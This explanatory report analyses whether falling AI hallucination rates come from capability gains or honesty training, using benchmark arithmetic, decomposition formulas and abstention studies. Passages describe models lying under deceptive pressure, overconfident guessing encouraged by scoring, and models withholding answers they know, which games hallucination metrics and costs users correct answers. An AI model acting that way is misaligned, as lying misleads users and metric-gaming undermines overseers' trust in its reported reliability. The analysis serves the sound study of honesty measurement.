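# Why AI Models Make Fewer False Statements: Capability Gains and Honesty Training

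## What can make a model's false statements fall?

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People ask them enormous numbers of factual questions, and some of the answers are false. Researchers call a fluent, plausible falsehood from a model a hallucination. Hallucinations "have become less common", according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press summary of an expert assessment that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs.

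Two kinds of change could explain why models make fewer false statements. Models know more than they did, and they search and reason better. Developers also train them to admit ignorance and to assert only what they believe. An outside observer can't tell which change removed a false statement just from its disappearance, so it helps to follow a single question through all the ways a model could stop getting it wrong.

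### One question and five remedies

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" This Google model has an optional reasoning mode, in which it writes intermediate text before answering. With reasoning off, it incorrectly answered "Jitari Malla".

A later model might have learned the fact. More training text or more parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) could be enough for it to give the right name immediately. A model with a search engine could instead look the answer up, without needing to remember anything about Nepal.

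Switching on reasoning corrected the model's answer in the experiment. The same model listed the kings in order and arrived at the correct name, Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. Gekhman and colleagues then extracted the facts from that reasoning, removed the one that gave the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning off. It answered correctly again. When they instead supplied meaningless filler of similar length, it named the seventh king. Recalling the first nine kings had evidently helped the model retrieve a tenth name that was already stored in its parameters.

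The model could also reply that it does not know. This would remove the false statement without improving the model's knowledge of Nepal.

The last remedy applies to a model that already has the right answer but gives a different one. For example, a travel company's brochure might name the wrong king, and its chatbot might have instructions to stick to the brochure. The model behind the chatbot would correctly answer "Birendra" when asked neutrally, but "Jitari Malla" when asked by a customer. Training that ended this behaviour would remove a false statement without teaching the model any new facts.

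Capability gains improve what a model knows, can look up or can work out by reasoning. Honesty-specific interventions aim to make a model abstain or stop asserting what it disbelieves. They include training, prompting and steering (directly adjusting a model's internal activity) when these are used to change what the model asserts given what it knows. Honesty here means saying what one believes and not claiming more confidence than one has, whether or not the belief is true.

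Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, gave this division a logical form:

- A system is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S.
- It is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true.
- It is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true.

A model is truthful if it is honest, meaning it states only what it believes, and free from delusion, meaning it has no false beliefs. A developer can therefore reduce false statements by making the model's statements match its beliefs more closely or by making its beliefs more accurate. Neither alone ensures truthfulness, because an honest model with wrong beliefs still states falsehoods, and a well-informed model may state what it does not believe. A model that has no beliefs and never states anything would count as honest, free from delusion and truthful, so a count of false statements means little without a count of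 the questions the model answered.

### Mistakes, guesses and lies

If a transcript contains the sentence "Jitari Malla was the 10th King of Nepal," a reader can't tell from the sentence alone which of three quite different failures produced it.

A false statement may be an honest mistake, where the model would give the same wrong name every time with the same confidence. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use this term for such errors in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* and argue that only more knowledge can remove them.

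A false statement may be an overconfident guess, in which the model has no settled answer but states one anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the lead author's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. A model whose answer changes each time has no belief about the date to report, so the honest reply was that it did not know.

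A false statement may also be a lie, as with the travel company's chatbot. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending the receiver to accept it as true. Whether models have beliefs is disputed, so Ren and colleagues use a behavioural substitute, the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to deceive. They write scenarios in which a false answer would plausibly mislead someone, rather than checking each reply for intent.

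Evans and colleagues defined an AI lie without reference to belief, as a false statement strategically selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. They worried that a developer could escape a belief-based standard by building a system whose beliefs nobody could identify. That is a serious objection to using belief in regulation, but it matters less for experiments on existing models, which often give stable answers to repeated neutral questions, so this report uses "lie" in the belief-based sense from here on.

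More knowledge prevents both honest mistakes and guesses. Greater willingness to abstain also prevents guesses. More knowledge does not prevent lies, and may even make them possible, since a model cannot contradict its belief about a fact unless it has a consistent one.

### What the tests count

The error rate is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, with abstentions counted as not wrong. To compute it, a grader compares each answer with a reference answer. The grader has no access to what the model would have answered on another attempt or in a neutral setting, so a mistake, a guess and a lie each add one error. Four tests recur in the evidence:

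- Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception, and counted every reply that avoids a false assertion as truthful, "No comment" included.
- Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with one indisputable answer each, on which a grading model marks every reply correct, incorrect or not attempted.
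- Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics to models without search, taking off a point for a wrong answer and giving zero for an abstention.
- MASK, the benchmark of Ren and colleagues, compares what a model asserts under pressure to deceive, across 1,500 examples, with what it answers when asked neutrally.

Grading rules can determine whether a gain in honesty lowers a model's measured error rate. In SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues mark a reply as incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even when the reply hedges the contradiction. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too, though the model is not sure, counts as incorrect. A model that learned to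 flag its doubts while still offering its best guess would therefore be more honest but show no fall in its SimpleQA error rate. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, accept expressions of uncertainty as truthful, including "I don't know" from a model that could have given the right answer.

Of the four tests, only MASK separates lies from other false statements. Ren and colleagues built it because they thought most tests that developers present as measures of honesty actually measure accuracy, which makes a more knowledgeable model appear more honest than it is.

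### Where in training each cause enters

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust its parameters until it predicts the next fragment of text well across a very large collection of documents. This produces a base model, which already contains most of the facts the finished model will have.

Much of a model's ignorance comes from its training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will make errors even if its training text contains none, when the facts follow no pattern from which a missing one could be inferred. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

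In pretraining, models also learn falsehoods that people repeat. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may lead to arthritis, probably because people so often write that it does. Lin and colleagues call this kind of error an imitative falsehood. GPT-3 also gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123, which is 152,643, because it had not learned multiplication well enough. Better pretraining should correct the arithmetic, but by Lin and colleagues' reasoning it could make imitative falsehoods more likely.

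Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers typically show it examples of good replies and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The scores can come from people, another model or an automatic check. Developers use this stage to teach long reasoning and the use of search, as well as abstention and candour, so a change in post-training can improve both capability and honesty.

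Post-training also affects whether a model can recall facts it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that can answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fails when asked which famous band played its first gig there. Better post-training or reasoning when answering may help a model retrieve a fact it has stored, but a missing fact needs to be fixed in pretraining.

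| What removes the false answer | Kind of cause | Where it mainly enters |
|---|---|---|
| The model has learned the fact | Capability gain | Pretraining |
| It looks the fact up | Capability gain | Post-training, plus a search tool at the time of use |
| It reasons its way to the fact | Capability gain | Post-training, plus extra computation at the time of use |
| It replies that it does not know | Honesty-specific intervention, in part | Post-training or the prompt |
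| It stops asserting what it disbelieves | Honesty-specific intervention | Post-training, the prompt or steering |

Reinforcement learning can also make models guess more. Suppose a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so the best policy is always to guess. Most popular benchmarks score answers this way, and Kalai and colleagues blame this scoring for the overconfident guesses that remain after post-training. They propose telling the model that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which makes answering worthwhile only when the answer's chance of being right exceeds t. AA-Omniscience deducts one point for a wrong answer, so its threshold is one half.

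### The boundary case: calibration

To say "I don't know" at the right moments, a model needs some internal signal of how likely it is to be right, which is an ability, and a disposition to act on that signal. Work on honesty has names for both. In *BeHonest*, Chern, Hu and colleagues (2024) call a model's awareness of its own knowledge boundaries "self-knowledge". *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) uses "self-expression" to mean faithfully expressing what a model knows.

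The usual measure is calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that the probabilities large models assigned to multiple-choice options were well calibrated, and that calibration improved with model size. Calibration looks like a capability, but they include it under the umbrella term "honesty" and describe recognising what one knows as a prerequisite of honesty.

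Later work supports the view that the signal comes from a model's capabilities. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They found that base models were well calibrated, although nobody had trained them to be. Their proposed explanation is that a model with 70% confidence on questions it gets right 60% of the time could predict text better by lowering that confidence, and that pretraining tends to find such easy improvements.

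Reinforcement learning for following instructions and step-by-step reasoning both broke this calibration in their experiments. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) also takes it as established that rewarding only correct answers worsens calibration and raises hallucination rates. However, the model may still retain information about how likely its answers are to be right. Kadavath and colleagues took a model trained on human feedback and recovered fairly good calibration on several tests just by adjusting its temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most likely outputs.

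Good calibration alone does not enable a model to identify which answers to withhold. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot use that confidence to pick out its errors. It also needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and a level of discrimination typical of published results. Cutting its errors to 5% by abstention required withholding 52% of its correct answers. They would rather have models give doubtful answers and express the doubt, but according to *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), matching expressed uncertainty to internal confidence remains largely unsolved.

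From here on, a better internal signal counts as a capability gain, and a closer match between that signal and what the model asserts counts as an honesty gain. For example, two models might both abstain whenever their confidence is below 50%. If the larger one withholds more of its wrong answers because its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones, the improvement is due to capability. If developers instead train one of them to abstain below 75%, and its errors fall, the improvement is due to honesty training. Some training changes both the signal and the reporting, and separating the two effects then requires measuring the signal before and after training.

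The question of attribution is how much of the fall in false statements comes from capability gains and how much from honesty training. Yona and colleagues argue that on closed-book questions, which a model answers from memory, most of the gain has come from knowing more facts and little from better awareness of where that knowledge ends. If they are right, further progress in capability will make errors rarer without making the remaining ones easier to spot or lies less likely. If honesty training had contributed a large share, researchers would already have a method they could work on directly.

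## How is a fall in errors divided between knowing more and guessing less?

A factual test that lets models decline to answer measures the shares of questions each model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined. Many developers publish only the share of correct answers. If they also publish the share of wrong answers, readers can calculate the share declined by subtraction. With these figures for two models, they can divide a fall in the error rate exactly into a part that comes with higher accuracy and a part that comes with fewer guesses, though interpreting the two parts takes more care.

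### Two routes to a lower error rate

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 54 wrong and declines to answer 6. Of the 60 questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer to 54, or 90%, instead of declining. This share is its conditional hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by the sum of wrong answers and abstentions.

Write a for accuracy, h for the conditional hallucination rate and E for the error rate. The share of questions the model does not get right is 1 − a, and it gives wrong answers to a fraction h of these, so

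E = (1 − a) × h

In the example, the error rate is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. A model can lower its error rate by getting more questions right, which reduces 1 − a, or by declining more of the questions it would get wrong, which reduces h.

Jackson and colleagues report h for AA-Omniscience under the name "hallucination rate". Their grading model can mark an answer partially correct, for instance "25" when the reference answer is 24.8, and they count such answers in the denominator, along with abstentions. The identity still holds because the denominator is still the number of questions the model did not get fully right. However, a model can lower h by giving vague answers as well as by abstaining.

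OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) uses "hallucination rate" for a different quantity, the share of all questions that a model answers incorrectly, which is E. DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* mixed up the two quantities when it defined AA-Omniscience's rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It also gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%, which can't both be shares of all questions because they add up to more than 100%. The model was wrong on 88% of the 46% of questions it didn't answer correctly, or about 40% of all questions. That fits its published net score (correct answers minus wrong answers) of 13.

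### Splitting the change between two models

Let accuracy go from a₁ to a₂ and the conditional hallucination rate from h₁ to h₂. The change in the error rate is then the sum of two terms:

- Accuracy term: −(a₂ − a₁) × (h₁ + h₂)/2
- Behaviour term: (1 − (a₁ + a₂)/2) × (h₂ − h₁)

The accuracy term is minus the change in accuracy multiplied by the average of the two values of h. The behaviour term is the change in h multiplied by the average share of questions that the models did not get right. The two terms add up to exactly (1 − a₂)h₂ − (1 − a₁)h₁.

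Kalai and colleagues published a useful example in September 2025, when OpenAI announced their paper. It compares o4-mini, a small reasoning model, with gpt-5-thinking-mini, which OpenAI describes as its successor. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer model answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%.

The error rate fell by 49 points, from 75% for o4-mini to 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, although accuracy also fell by 2 points. The share of questions not answered correctly that were answered wrongly (h) fell from 98.7% (75/76) to 33.3% (26/78). Multiplying the 2-point fall in accuracy by the average h of 66% gives the accuracy term, which adds about 1.3 points to the error rate. Multiplying the 65.4-point fall in h by the average share of questions not answered correctly, 77%, gives the behaviour term, which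 removes about 50.3 points.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives SimpleQA results for two more pairs of predecessor and successor models, all without web access. The gpt-oss model card adds a pair of different-sized models from the same release.

| Models compared on SimpleQA | Error rate | Accuracy term (points) | Behaviour term (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini → gpt-5-thinking-mini | 75% → 26% | +1.3 | −50.3 |
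| o3 → gpt-5-thinking | 46% → 40% | −0.9 | −5.1 |
| GPT-4o → gpt-5-main | 52% → 47% | −1.8 | −3.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b → gpt-oss-120b | 91.4% → 78.2% | −9.7 | −3.5 |

In the three GPT-5 rows, most of the fall comes from the behaviour term. The middle two rows are less certain because OpenAI rounded the figures to whole percentages. It reports accuracies of 54% for o3 and 55% for gpt-5-thinking, so the accuracy term, the unrounded gap between them, could be anything from zero to nearly 2 of the 6 points.

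In the gpt-oss row, by contrast, higher accuracy accounts for about three quarters of the difference in errors. The larger model gets 16.8% of questions right and the smaller one 6.7%. On PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about people, the larger model's accuracy was 14.3 points higher, which removed 9.5 points of error. But its conditional hallucination rate was also higher, at 70% against 63%, which added back 5.4 points. Its error rate was therefore only 4.1 points lower.

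### Credit depends on the order

The earlier model, with an accuracy of 40% and an h of 90%, makes 54 errors per 100 questions. Raising its accuracy to 70% would reduce the errors to 27, and so would halving h to 45%. Making both changes would reduce them to 13.5.

Each change, the rise in accuracy or the drop in h, removes 27 errors if it comes first and 13.5 if it comes second. Whichever comes first therefore gets twice the credit, although the final model is the same in either order.

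This happens because the two changes overlap. A model can avoid a false answer about the tenth king of Nepal either by learning his name or by declining the question, and doing both prevents no more errors than doing one. Of the 54 original errors, 13.5 are ones that either change would have prevented on its own. This overlap is called an interaction. Even if a developer made the two changes in both orders and counted every error along the way, there would be no reason to assign those 13.5 errors to one change over the other.

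One way to settle the split is to adopt a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort. Each contributor gets the average of what it adds across every possible order of arrival, which is called its Shapley value. In the example, the rise in accuracy removes 27 errors in one order and 13.5 in the other, so its share is 20.25, and the share for the drop in h is the same. The midpoint split follows this rule because one order multiplies the change in accuracy by the old h, the other multiplies it by the new h, and the midpoint formula uses the average of the two.

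The shares given by the Shapley value add up to the total, and two changes with identical effects get equal shares. These properties are sensible, but the method is still a convention, and its results depend on how one lists the contributors. Suppose that more training text, a search tool and abstention training each halve whatever errors are left, so that together they bring 80 errors down to 10. As three separate contributors, each gets a third of the 70 errors removed, or 23.3. If training text and search instead count as a single contributor called "capability", abstention training's share rises to 25, the average of the 40 errors it removes if it comes first and the 10 it removes if it comes last.

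The order of the changes does not matter when their effects are expressed as ratios. In the example, each change halves the error rate, whichever comes first. For OpenAI's small models, the share of questions not answered correctly was multiplied by 1.03 and h by 0.34, so the error rate was multiplied by 0.35. But ratios do not measure how many errors each change removed, which is normally what someone dividing up the credit wants to know.

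How much the order matters depends on the size of the overlap. For o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini it hardly matters, because accuracy barely changed. The behaviour term removes 49.7 points in one order and 51.0 in the other. The order would matter much more for a pair of models several years apart, where accuracy and h had both changed a lot.

### What the two terms mix together

The split divides the change in errors into an accuracy term and a behaviour term, but it does not by itself show what caused either. It is therefore not enough to attribute the accuracy term to capability or the behaviour term to honesty training.

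Accuracy is an imperfect measure of knowledge because it includes lucky guesses. Kalai and colleagues make this point about o4-mini, which gains some accuracy by guessing but also makes more errors. Per 100 questions, o4-mini answered 51 more than gpt-5-thinking-mini and got 2 more right. If about 4% of those extra answers were lucky guesses, the two models could have equal knowledge, and the accuracy term of 1.3 points would not reflect any difference in it.

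A more serious problem is that a model can lower h by refusing to give answers that it knows. Suppose the model with 40 right answers, 54 wrong ones and 6 abstentions starts declining 20 of the questions it used to get right. It now has 20 right answers, 54 wrong ones and 26 abstentions. Its conditional hallucination rate drops from 90% to 67.5%, although it makes the same 54 false statements as before. In the midpoint split, the behaviour term removes 15.75 points and the accuracy term adds 15.75. The model knows as much as before and has become less useful, but the split records a large improvement in behaviour and an equally large loss of knowledge.

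*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with eleven models on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The prompts told each model to list the information a question required, rate its confidence in each item, and answer only if the average rating reached a threshold. Compared with prompts that made the models reason and then always answer, the strictest threshold reduced the average error rate from 13.1% to 8.9%. It also reduced correct answers from 86.9% of all questions to about 79%, a loss of roughly two correct answers for every error avoided. Applied to these averages, the midpoint split gives a behaviour term that removes about 10 points from the error rate and an accuracy term that adds about 6. Since only the prompts changed, the models had the same facts stored throughout, and the 6 points come mostly from answers that they could have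 given but withheld.

A model that abstains on every question gets an h of zero, the best possible value. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their net score, because such a model would score 0, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models they first tested. They considered this case rare, since all of those models attempted at least 42% of the questions.

MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had a hallucination rate of 1%, the lowest of any model on an earlier version of Jackson and colleagues' AA-Omniscience leaderboard. Artificial Analysis (2026), the testing firm that runs the leaderboard, gave the model a net score of −1, the best in its size class, and described its habit of declining most questions as "an honest posture". That seems a fair description of a model that knows very little. But if both figures describe the same run, the model got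 at most about 1% of the questions right, and its hallucination rate doesn't show how far to trust a model that does answer questions.

In September 2026 Artificial Analysis reported results for the slightly larger MiniCPM5-2B, which attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% of all questions right. Its h was 22%, so by the identity its error rate was 0.92 × 0.22, or about 20%, which matches its net score of −12. Qwen3.5 9B, a larger model that attempted far more questions, had an accuracy of 16% and a net score of −53, which implies an error rate of 69% and an h of 82%. When the models did answer, they were wrong at similar rates, about 71% for MiniCPM5-2B and 81% for Qwen3.5 9B, even though the larger model's h was almost four times as high.

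These quirks affect the rankings that developers compete on. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis gave AA-Omniscience a 15% weight in its main index of model capability, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for "non-hallucination" (1 − h). A model that declined every question would receive the full 5% and none of the 10%. The larger weight on accuracy makes this a poor strategy, but a developer could still raise a model's non-hallucination score by training it to withhold answers it knows.

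Capability gains can also raise or lower h. OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined SimpleQA questions more often than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o. *Introducing SimpleQA* suggests that they may use their reasoning to identify questions they cannot answer correctly. If so, better reasoning would be counted in the behaviour column, even with no honesty training.

New knowledge can raise h. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right and 30 wrong, and declines 30. It then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined. It still makes 30 errors but now declines only 10 questions, so h rises from 50% to 75%. In the behaviour term, this would look like greater recklessness, although the model only stopped declining questions it could now answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that learning more can also make abstention harder. A small model that knows no Māori can simply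 say so when asked a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some has to judge how confident it is.

To infer causes from the two columns, researchers need to use tests of hidden knowledge to find out whether a model knew the answers it withheld or got wrong. They also need to rule out the effects of the many other changes between releases.

### Comparing models at equal caution

A model that knows less can still make fewer errors if it answers fewer questions. In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, gpt-5-thinking-nano, the smallest of the GPT-5 reasoning models, was wrong on 31% of questions and right on 11%. The full-size gpt-5-thinking was wrong on 40% and right on 55%. Of the questions each model answered, the small one got 74% wrong and the large one 42%.

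Statisticians use two numbers to describe a system that may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of questions it answers. Selective risk, or just risk, is the share of those answers that are wrong. The error rate is coverage multiplied by risk, so a model can reduce its error rate by answering less often even if its answers become no more reliable. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) treats the risk of a system that always abstains as undefined, because there are no answers to check. This is more sensible than h, which gives such a system a perfect score of zero.

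A single pair of numbers still depends on how cautious the model was. A risk–coverage curve removes this effect. To draw one, researchers have the model answer every question and give each answer a confidence score. They keep only the answers above some confidence threshold and record the coverage and the risk. They then lower the threshold step by step, recording both again each time, until every answer is included.

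The right-hand end of the curve, at full coverage, shows how often the model is wrong when it has to answer every question. More knowledge lowers this end. The shape of the rest depends on how well the model's confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. With random scores, withholding the least confident answers would remove right and wrong ones in equal proportion, so the curve would be flat. With perfect scores, the model would withhold every wrong answer before any right one, and risk would fall to zero once coverage dropped to the share of questions it could get right. Making a model more cautious without changing its knowledge or confidence scores only moves it to another point on the same curve.

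Şenol's experiment gives several such points, averaged over the eleven models. The first row is for the prompts under which the models always answered.

| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13.1% |
| 0.50 | 94.5% | 11.5% |
| 0.80 | 93.7% | 11.2% |
| 0.90 | 87.6% | 10.3% |

The models' confidence gave some information about which answers were wrong, but not much. Random abstention would have left the risk at 13.1%, while perfect confidence scores would have brought it below 1% at the same coverage as the strictest threshold.

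Terven and colleagues compared two ways of deciding which answers to release from one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. One used the model's own calibrated estimate of how likely an answer was to be correct. The other used a selector, a separate copy of the model trained only to judge answers. Both methods chose from the same set of answers, so the knowledge behind them was the same. On the TriviaQA trivia test, the selector released answers to 30.9% of questions, compared with 20.2% for the model's own estimate. The share of released answers that were wrong was also lower with the selector, at 14.5% compared with 23.0%.

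The selector raises the share of all questions answered correctly from about 16% to 26%, but this improvement does not show up in E or h. The error rate E, which is coverage multiplied by risk, is 4.6% with the model's own estimate and 4.5% with the selector. The conditional hallucination rate h rises from 5.5% to 6.1% because the selector abstains less, which makes the denominator smaller.

A curve describes a model on a particular set of questions and may look quite different on another. When Terven and colleagues applied the selector to a second test, NQ-Open, without refitting it, the selector still did better than the model's own estimate. But under a scoring rule that penalized errors, it did worse than abstaining on every question.

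If one model's curve lies below another's at every level of coverage, it is the better model for any user who cares only about right and wrong answers. Otherwise the choice depends on how harmful an error is. On the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version of the test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and an h of 11%, so it gets about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% right and has a net score of 46, so it gets 22% wrong. Per 100 questions, Fable gives about 9 more correct answers and about 17 more false ones. It is the better choice only if, for a given user, a false answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. Kalai and colleagues make the general point that when a test does not state how confident a model should be before answering, no single model is best unless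 it is always right.

Developers rarely publish whole curves, so most comparisons rest on one point per model. Between OpenAI's small models o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, coverage fell from 99% to 48% and risk from 76% to 54%. If o4-mini had withheld 51 of its 99 answers at random, its risk would have stayed at 76%, with about 12 right answers and 36 wrong ones left. Its h would still have dropped from 98.7% to 41%, purely from indiscriminate refusal. gpt-5-thinking-mini did much better, with 22 right and 26 wrong.

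These totals could mean that OpenAI trained the newer model to decline questions at confidence levels where o4-mini would still answer, or that the newer model's confidence better predicts whether its answers are right. Researchers could test this by scoring o4-mini's confidence in each of its answers and keeping the 48 with the highest scores. If 22 of those were right, a stricter threshold alone would explain the improvement. If only 15 were right, the newer model would have to be able to answer more of these questions correctly or be better at identifying which ones it can answer.

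## How can one tell whether a model knew the answer it got wrong?

gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% of SimpleQA answers right, but it may have known more or less than that, because accuracy includes lucky guesses and leaves out answers the model knew but withheld. A wrong answer also doesn't show whether the model knew the right one. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates cases where a model lacks the right answer from cases where it has the answer stored but gives a different one, and finds that the second kind happens often.

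### Four unknowns and two scores

Suppose that a model either knows the answer to a question or does not, and that it never gives a wrong answer when it knows the right one. Four quantities then determine its scores:

- k is the share of questions whose answers it knows.
- r is the chance that it abstains on a question it knows.
- q is the chance that it attempts a question it does not know.
- g is the chance that such an attempt, which is a guess, turns out right.

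A model answers correctly when it states something it knows or guesses right, and incorrectly when it guesses wrong.

Correct = k(1 − r) + (1 − k)qg

Wrong = (1 − k)q(1 − g)

The share of abstentions follows from the shares of right and wrong answers, so a test yields only two independent numbers for four unknowns. Many models could therefore produce the same scores. All three invented models below get 22% of questions right and 26% wrong.

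| Invented model | k | r | q | g | Accuracy if it had to answer everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows little but guesses well | 10% | 0% | 42% | 32% | 38% |
| States everything it knows | 22% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 22% |
| Withholds over half of what it knows | 50% | 56% | 52% | 0% | 50% |

These scores fit any value of k from 0% to 74%. It can't be higher because the model can't have known the 26% it got wrong. More training text would most help the model that knows 10% of the answers, while the one that knows 50% could more than double its correct answers just by stating what it knows.

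### What a forced run adds

Researchers can obtain a third number by asking the same questions again and requiring an answer to every one. Forced accuracy, F, includes everything the model knows plus its lucky guesses:

F = k + (1 − k)g

If guesses almost never succeed, as with open questions about obscure names and dates, F is simply k.

Out of 100 questions, another invented model gets 22 right and 26 wrong when it may abstain, and 30 right when it may not. If g is zero, it knows 30 of the answers. It gave only 22 of them when it could abstain, so it withheld 8, and r is 8/30, or about 0.27. It gave wrong answers to 26 of the 70 questions whose answers it did not know, so q is 26/70, or about 0.37.

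The value of q does not depend on the assumption about guessing. A forced model gets (1 − k)(1 − g) of the questions wrong, and the same product appears in the formula for wrong answers, so

Wrong = (1 − F) × q

Here q is the share of the model's forced errors that it still makes when it is free to abstain. The identity E = (1 − F) × q has the same form as the earlier one, E = (1 − a) × h, with forced accuracy F in place of accuracy a and q in place of the conditional hallucination rate h. Unlike h, F and q stay the same when a model merely starts declining questions it used to get right, so the midpoint split applied to them would correctly record no change.

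Half of this experiment has already been done for OpenAI's two small models. o4-mini abstained on only 1% of SimpleQA questions, so its 24% accuracy is almost what it would score if forced to answer every question. If gpt-5-thinking-mini also scored about 24% when forced to answer, the two models would know about the same amount. If it scored 30%, it would know more than o4-mini, even though its published accuracy is 2 points lower.

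Unlike q, the estimates of k and r are sensitive to lucky guesses. If guesses in the invented example succeeded 10% of the time, k would fall from 30% to 22% and r from 27% to 14%. At a success rate of about 15%, r would be zero, meaning that the model had withheld nothing and the 8 extra correct answers in the forced run were all lucky guesses.

Models can guess the answers to open questions often enough that a correct answer doesn't prove knowledge. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) reports a run in which Qwen3-8B, answering from documents it had retrieved, was forced to answer questions it had declined. It was right on 10.94% of those, compared with 53.84% of the questions it chose to answer. The paper concludes that the abstentions reflected genuine uncertainty, which seems right for most of them. But the 10.94% could be lucky guesses,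 answers the model knew but withheld, or a mixture.

Lucky guesses are easier to correct for when questions have fixed options. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports a test in which models were given true-or-false questions they had abstained on, but without the "Unknown" option. A blind guess is right half the time, so if a model answers a share F of these questions correctly, the share it knew is 2F − 1. F ranged from 52.5% to 83.4% across six combinations of model and dataset, which implies that the models knew between 5% and 67% of the answers they had declined to give. The pooled figure was about 32%.

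*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 1,800 four-option questions about financial facts from January to September 2026. Each model answered every question three times with a forced choice and three times with "IDK" (I don't know) as an extra option. The last three columns are estimates from the models' scores, with g set to 25% because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

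| Model | Forced accuracy | Right / wrong when free to abstain | k | r | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 3.5% / 0.1% | 38% | 91% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 9.5% / 3.1% | 22% | 62% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 18.9% / 17.4% | 17% | 24% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 37.5% | 10.8% / 4.6% | 17% | 44% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.6% | 9.8% / 7.3% | 14% | 48% | 11% |

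Astra gave more correct answers than Terra when both were forced to answer. When they were free to abstain, Terra gave over five times as many correct answers as Astra, so those scores alone would wrongly suggest that Terra knew far more. Astra made almost no errors when it could abstain, partly because it knew more, but mostly because it declined 96.4% of the questions. The prompt may have contributed to this high abstention rate by telling models to choose IDK only when "the available information is insufficient", which a model could take to mean information in the prompt.

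These estimates also assume that a model either knows an answer or doesn't. On the questions Astra declined, it was right about 52% of the time when forced to answer. It may have known some of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest, or it may have narrowed almost every question to two options without being sure of either. In the second case, it had little knowledge to withhold, and declining would be sensible whenever a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

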